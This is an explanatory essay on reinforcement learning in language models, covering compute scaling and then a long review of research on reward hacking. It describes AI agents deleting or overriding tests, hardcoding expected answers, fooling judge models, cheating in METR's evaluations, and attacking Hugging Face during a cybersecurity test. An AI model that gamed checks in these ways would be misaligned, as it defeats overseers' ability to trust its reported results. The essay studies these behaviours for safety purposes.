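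Ord then makes a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier studies suggest that achieving the same improvement by using more compute per answer takes about 1,000 times as much. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as compute per answer does, the same improvement would take 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

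The first increases in RL were cheap because RL started as a tiny part of the total training cost. According to a chart from xAI, RL for its Grok 4 model used about as much computing as pretraining. Ord wrote in November 2025 that developers might increase RL by another factor of 10 or 100, but that further increases would no longer be cheap after that.

The lack of information in a reward doesn't quite explain these poor returns. If RL needed 10,000 times more computing than pretraining for every bit, its progress would start later on a logarithmic chart but rise just as steeply. For the curve to be flatter, rollouts would have to provide less information per unit of computing as training continued. Longer attempts could have this effect. If the length of an attempt grew in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times more computing would allow only about ten times as many attempts,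 and the slope would be half as steep.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord has too little data for firm conclusions. He had to read the slopes from a few points, and OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis of the original charts. Ord cites a later version that includes relative amounts, which answers part of this objection. But the slope can change with the training method. In one study at a much smaller scale, another method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore best read as describing only OpenAI's early reasoning models on competition mathematics.

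Ord also claims that most of the gain from RL comes from longer reasoning. He compares an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. With answers of the same length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from writing about 30 times as much. Epoch AI agrees that gains from RL come largely with longer outputs, but adds that RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, no matter how much computing they used at run time.

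Ord credits RL with making longer reasoning productive, so longer reasoning is not really an alternative explanation to RL. Length alone doesn't help much, as Gandhi and colleagues found when they prepared Llama for RL with meaningless filler. To benefit from 30 times more tokens, a model has to try different approaches, notice which ones fail and use what it has found. Much of the gain that Ord attributes to longer reasoning could therefore come from these skills.

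### Amount of information and importance

A model's knowledge of place names contains far more information than the UCB rule, which fits on one line. But a model could forget a thousand villages without becoming a noticeably worse agent, while a rule like UCB can determine whether the model explores at all. A count of bits doesn't reflect this difference, so the small number of bits a model gets from RL is a poor guide to how important they are.

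Developers' spending also suggests that the number of bits in a training signal is a poor measure of its value. xAI spent as much on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4, which it would have had little reason to do if usefulness depended on the number of bits. This doesn't mean that the two stages contributed equally to the model. More pretraining brings only small gains after a very large run, so RL may be the better use of the next dollar even if pretraining supplied most of the model's abilities.

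The argument from information is convincing for a model's knowledge. Language, facts, programming and most of the primitives an agent uses contain too much information for pass-or-fail rewards to have supplied them in any affordable training run. The argument is much weaker for search-and-exploit competence. A model that can already read code, edit it and run tests may need only a small change to learn when to abandon one repair and try another. Venhoff and colleagues' results on when models use their existing skills suggest that RL could supply that change.

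But a change small enough to learn from rewards may also be small enough to learn from examples. Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned by imitation how to explore, and developers routinely use distillation to give one model another's reasoning habits. In the made-up example, an agent trained without RL succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and one trained without imitation never earns a reward. A reliable agent needs the last ten bits, but they could come from RL or, if someone has suitable examples, from more imitation.

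## Does exploiting flaws in a task come from reinforcement learning?

A coding agent can earn its reward by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code, if the checking program allows it. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when an agent scores well on a task in a way its designer did not intend. These hacks are useful evidence about how well an agent can find and exploit flaws, because developers rarely demonstrate them on purpose.

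RL could contribute to hacking in different ways, and we would expect different evidence for each. If RL teaches the hack itself, the model before RL should not produce it in any feasible number of attempts. If RL teaches the model to keep looking for flaws, the trained agent should find new ones in tasks it never trained on. If RL only makes a known hack more likely, how often the model hacks before RL should help predict its hacking during RL.

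### Reward without human examples

RL can find strategies in games without any human examples. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on RL and games, reports that AlphaZero became stronger than the best earlier programs in chess, shogi and Go through self-play alone. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined about 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Since AlphaZero was stronger despite searching far less, much of its strength must have come from what it had learned about which positions and moves were worth examining.

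These games made this possible because even random play produces a winner, and their exact rules let a computer play huge numbers of games quickly. Winning is also exactly what the designers want, so a strange move that wins counts as a discovery.

In other games, the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for scoring points, and it found a way to score points without finishing. The agent had read no human text and nobody had shown it this strategy, so it learned the hack through RL.

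A game agent can find such a route by accident because it has only a few possible actions and often scores points along the way. A language model's first hack has to come from something it learned earlier, so the boat race doesn't show where language models' hacks come from.

### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, gamed the task when they played chess as agents (Thaman, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 2026). The result drew attention to reinforcement learning (RL) as a possible cause, but RL is not the only difference between reasoning models and earlier ones. The study also covered only one toy setting (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026).

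Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a programming problem includes a test that expects a wrong answer, so a model that passes every test must have gamed the tests. They compared four pairs of open models, each with one version from before RL on reasoning and one from after.

The later version gamed the task more often than the earlier one in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already imitated solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with RL. That earlier model may have picked up some of the tendency to hack by imitating them.

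This is better evidence than the chess study, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, went through fine-tuning between its rounds of RL. Some of the earlier models also struggled with the more complicated settings, so they may have seemed honest only because they couldn't get far enough to hack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the later models were repeating hacks that had earned reward in training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to hacks.

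Thaman found a larger difference on tasks that can also be solved honestly, such as searching through logs or speeding up a program. DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both models were built from the same base model. DeepSeek applied RL directly to it to make R1-Zero, but relied mainly on SFT to make V3. SFT may have made V3 more honest than the base model, so testing the base model would show how much of the gap RL created.

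The exact size of the gap is also doubtful. Thaman ran ten examples of each kind of task, with six steps in each. A single hack would have been more than 1% of the cases for any one kind, even if all 35 of the longer chains of tasks had been of that kind. Yet V3's rates for the four kinds of task are between 0.4% and 0.8%, lower than a single hack would give. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, treats the comparison as suggestive evidence from one model family.

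Thaman's results also show that a capable model need not hack often. Claude Opus 4.5 completed more of the standard tasks than any other of the 13 models and never hacked on them. Thaman describes RL as only one part of how Anthropic trained the model. When he made the tasks harder to solve honestly without adding new flaws, Opus 4.5 hacked in 1.2% of cases, and R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%.

Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic followed a single model through RL on tasks that it could hack. They report that the starting version never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of recent incidents in which models did. Comparing the model with its own earlier version avoids many of the differences found between separate models. But the result mainly concerns the effects of reward hacking, and the starting version might still carry out attacks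 in attempts they didn't sample.

### Making a rare hack common

To find out where a hack comes from, researchers need to control what the model learns before RL. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a programming version of the Countdown puzzle. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that tests it. The reward depends on passing the test, while the researchers separately check whether the arithmetic is right.

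They first trained eight instruction-tuned models with RL alone. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these attempts (about 1.2%) were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't solve a puzzle.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but several of them began to during RL. By the end of RL, Qwen2.5-7B hacked on 96% of puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to zero. When the researchers removed the few hacks from the fine-tuning examples and repeated the same RL, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked at all. In this model, RL made hacking common only when the examples had demonstrated it.

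The demonstrations also influenced which hack the model used. Qwen2.5-7B disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to hack through RL alone, changed the puzzle into one it could solve. This second case is the closest these experiments come to RL teaching a language model a hack. To confirm that RL taught it, researchers would have to sample the original model thousands of times and find no such attempt.

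A hack that appears during RL may also be left over from earlier RL. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) therefore uses two models from late 2024, before developers routinely trained models with RLVR. Results also depend on the task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), base models from three families all ended training with hack rates of 45% to 50%, so Khalifa and colleagues' result of two models in eight is not a general rate.

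Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a model's behaviour before RL predicts which hack it will adopt. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics at all. For each kind of empty answer, Lyu and colleagues calculated

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

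Here $N$ is the number of answers the model writes in each training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of its answers that use the hack before RL, and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of problems on which the judge accepts such an answer. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded hacks per step at the start of RL. With 256 answers per step, a hack that the model uses 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A hack that the model uses 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3, so it should take hold later even though it fools the judge more often.

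Before changing the model's fine-tuning data, Lyu and colleagues found only 19 empty answers in nearly 175,000 attempts, and no hack took hold in 300 steps of RL. They therefore added 14 kinds of empty answer to the data in different amounts. A hack then took hold in 12 of the main runs, and the first to do so was always the one that appeared most often in the fine-tuning data. The hack that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

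These results support the view that RL makes a known hack more likely. A few successes among very many attempts did not give RL enough to build on, but more frequent successes did. However, exposure predicted only which hack came first, and in some runs the model later switched to a different hack that the judge accepted more often.

Hacks became common only on hard problems, and the GRPO formula explains why. Suppose the coding agent cheats in one of eight attempts to repair an invoice. If it can't repair the invoice honestly, the cheating attempt is the only one that passes and gets an advantage of about +2.65. If five of the other attempts repair the invoice honestly, six of the eight pass and the cheating attempt gets only about +0.58. GRPO therefore reinforces the same hack much more strongly on tasks that the agent can't yet do.

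A model's starting rate of hacking only partly determines how soon hacking becomes common during RL. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 RL runs on programming problems and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach this point than models that hacked less. The time also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and chance.

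More attempts per problem made hacking start earlier, probably because a larger group of attempts is more likely to include a rare hack. Deng and colleagues also used a simulation of training to choose a better order for the same problems, and the model then trained for almost twice as long before hacking took over. These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who kept the training settings fixed and compared hacks within the same run. Together, the two studies suggest that a hack usually has to appear in some attempts before RL can spread it, and that the way RL is set up affects how fast it spreads.

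### Hacks learned from text and examples

Training that never rewards hacking can also make a model more likely to hack. In a preliminary study, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues used next-token training on two sets of invented documents about Anthropic's Claude models. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said it never hacks. Neither set contained an example of a hack.

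The documents changed how the models behaved. In the largest model, the hacking rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set, or fell to 3.5% after training on the second. In a Claude Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set, or fell to 2.9% with the second. One of the other models showed no increase. The classifier that counted hacks applied some vague criteria, such as whether a product review was too positive.

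Blatant cheating remained very rare. After a short stage of RL that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on the first set tried to override the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the model not trained on the documents. More realistic training removed this difference. The researchers also used about 150 million tokens of text about hacking, a far higher concentration than in ordinary pretraining.

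Training documents can affect how a model responds to RL even when its behaviour before RL gives little sign of it. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models to be helpful, after which the models showed very little interest in reward, and then applied RL in a simple environment that encouraged hacking. All of the models hacked more afterwards, but those first trained on documents about Claude hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

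Demonstrations have a more direct effect. According to Thaman, *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning models on minor hacks led them to hack in new settings and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ones. The study shows that imitation can be enough to produce hacking that spreads to new settings. However, Khalifa and colleagues point out that most of the examples were hacks the researchers had deliberately collected. Ordinary training data would contain far fewer hacks.

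Hacking learned through RL can also spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. In a 2025 Anthropic study summarised by Thaman, a model that learned to hack during RL on programming tasks later deceived people and sabotaged work in some tests. Since hacking can spread this way after either kind of training, we can't tell from the spread alone which kind a model received.

### Do agents learn to look for flaws?

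Persistence is the hardest of the possible effects to test, because an agent can hack a new task with a trick it already knows. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 4% before training to 41% after SFT and RL. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after SFT and 17% after RL, so most of the increase came during RL.

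In the puzzle, the models overrode the test, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their code, a hack that their training examples had not shown. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. However, copying expected answers is a familiar shortcut that the models could have known from pretraining. RL may have made them more likely to take an obvious shortcut without making them better at searching for a hidden one.

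Thaman closed known flaws by protecting the scoring files, checking each step more strictly and limiting what the agents could read. Hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while success on the tasks hardly changed. This suggests that the agents were not determined to cheat, since more of them might then have looked for another way. But they had only 15 minutes for each task, and Thaman's automatic rules may have missed unfamiliar hacks.

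Longer reasoning gives an agent more opportunity to look for flaws, but it can also lead the agent to reconsider using them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that longer reasoning increased gaming slightly overall. All six models they tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

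Cheating has become common enough to distort measurements of what leading models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, and the result depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
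|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates reliable. Its tasks can't measure horizons as long as the highest estimate, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several informative long tasks. The spread in the estimates shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit flaws in tasks that it might not have completed honestly, an ability its developers did not want. METR says the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend only on training.

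In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. It is unknown whether RL taught them to go to such lengths. The Decoder reports that METR has since urged developers to let independent investigators check whether particular RL runs reinforced such behaviour.

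Anthropic says that reward hacking in RL becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Training one copy of a model on flawed tasks and another on repaired versions would show how much rewarding hacks in flawed tasks contributes to the behaviour. To test for persistence, researchers could then give both copies new tasks in which the familiar hacks no longer work, and count how many other routes each one tries.
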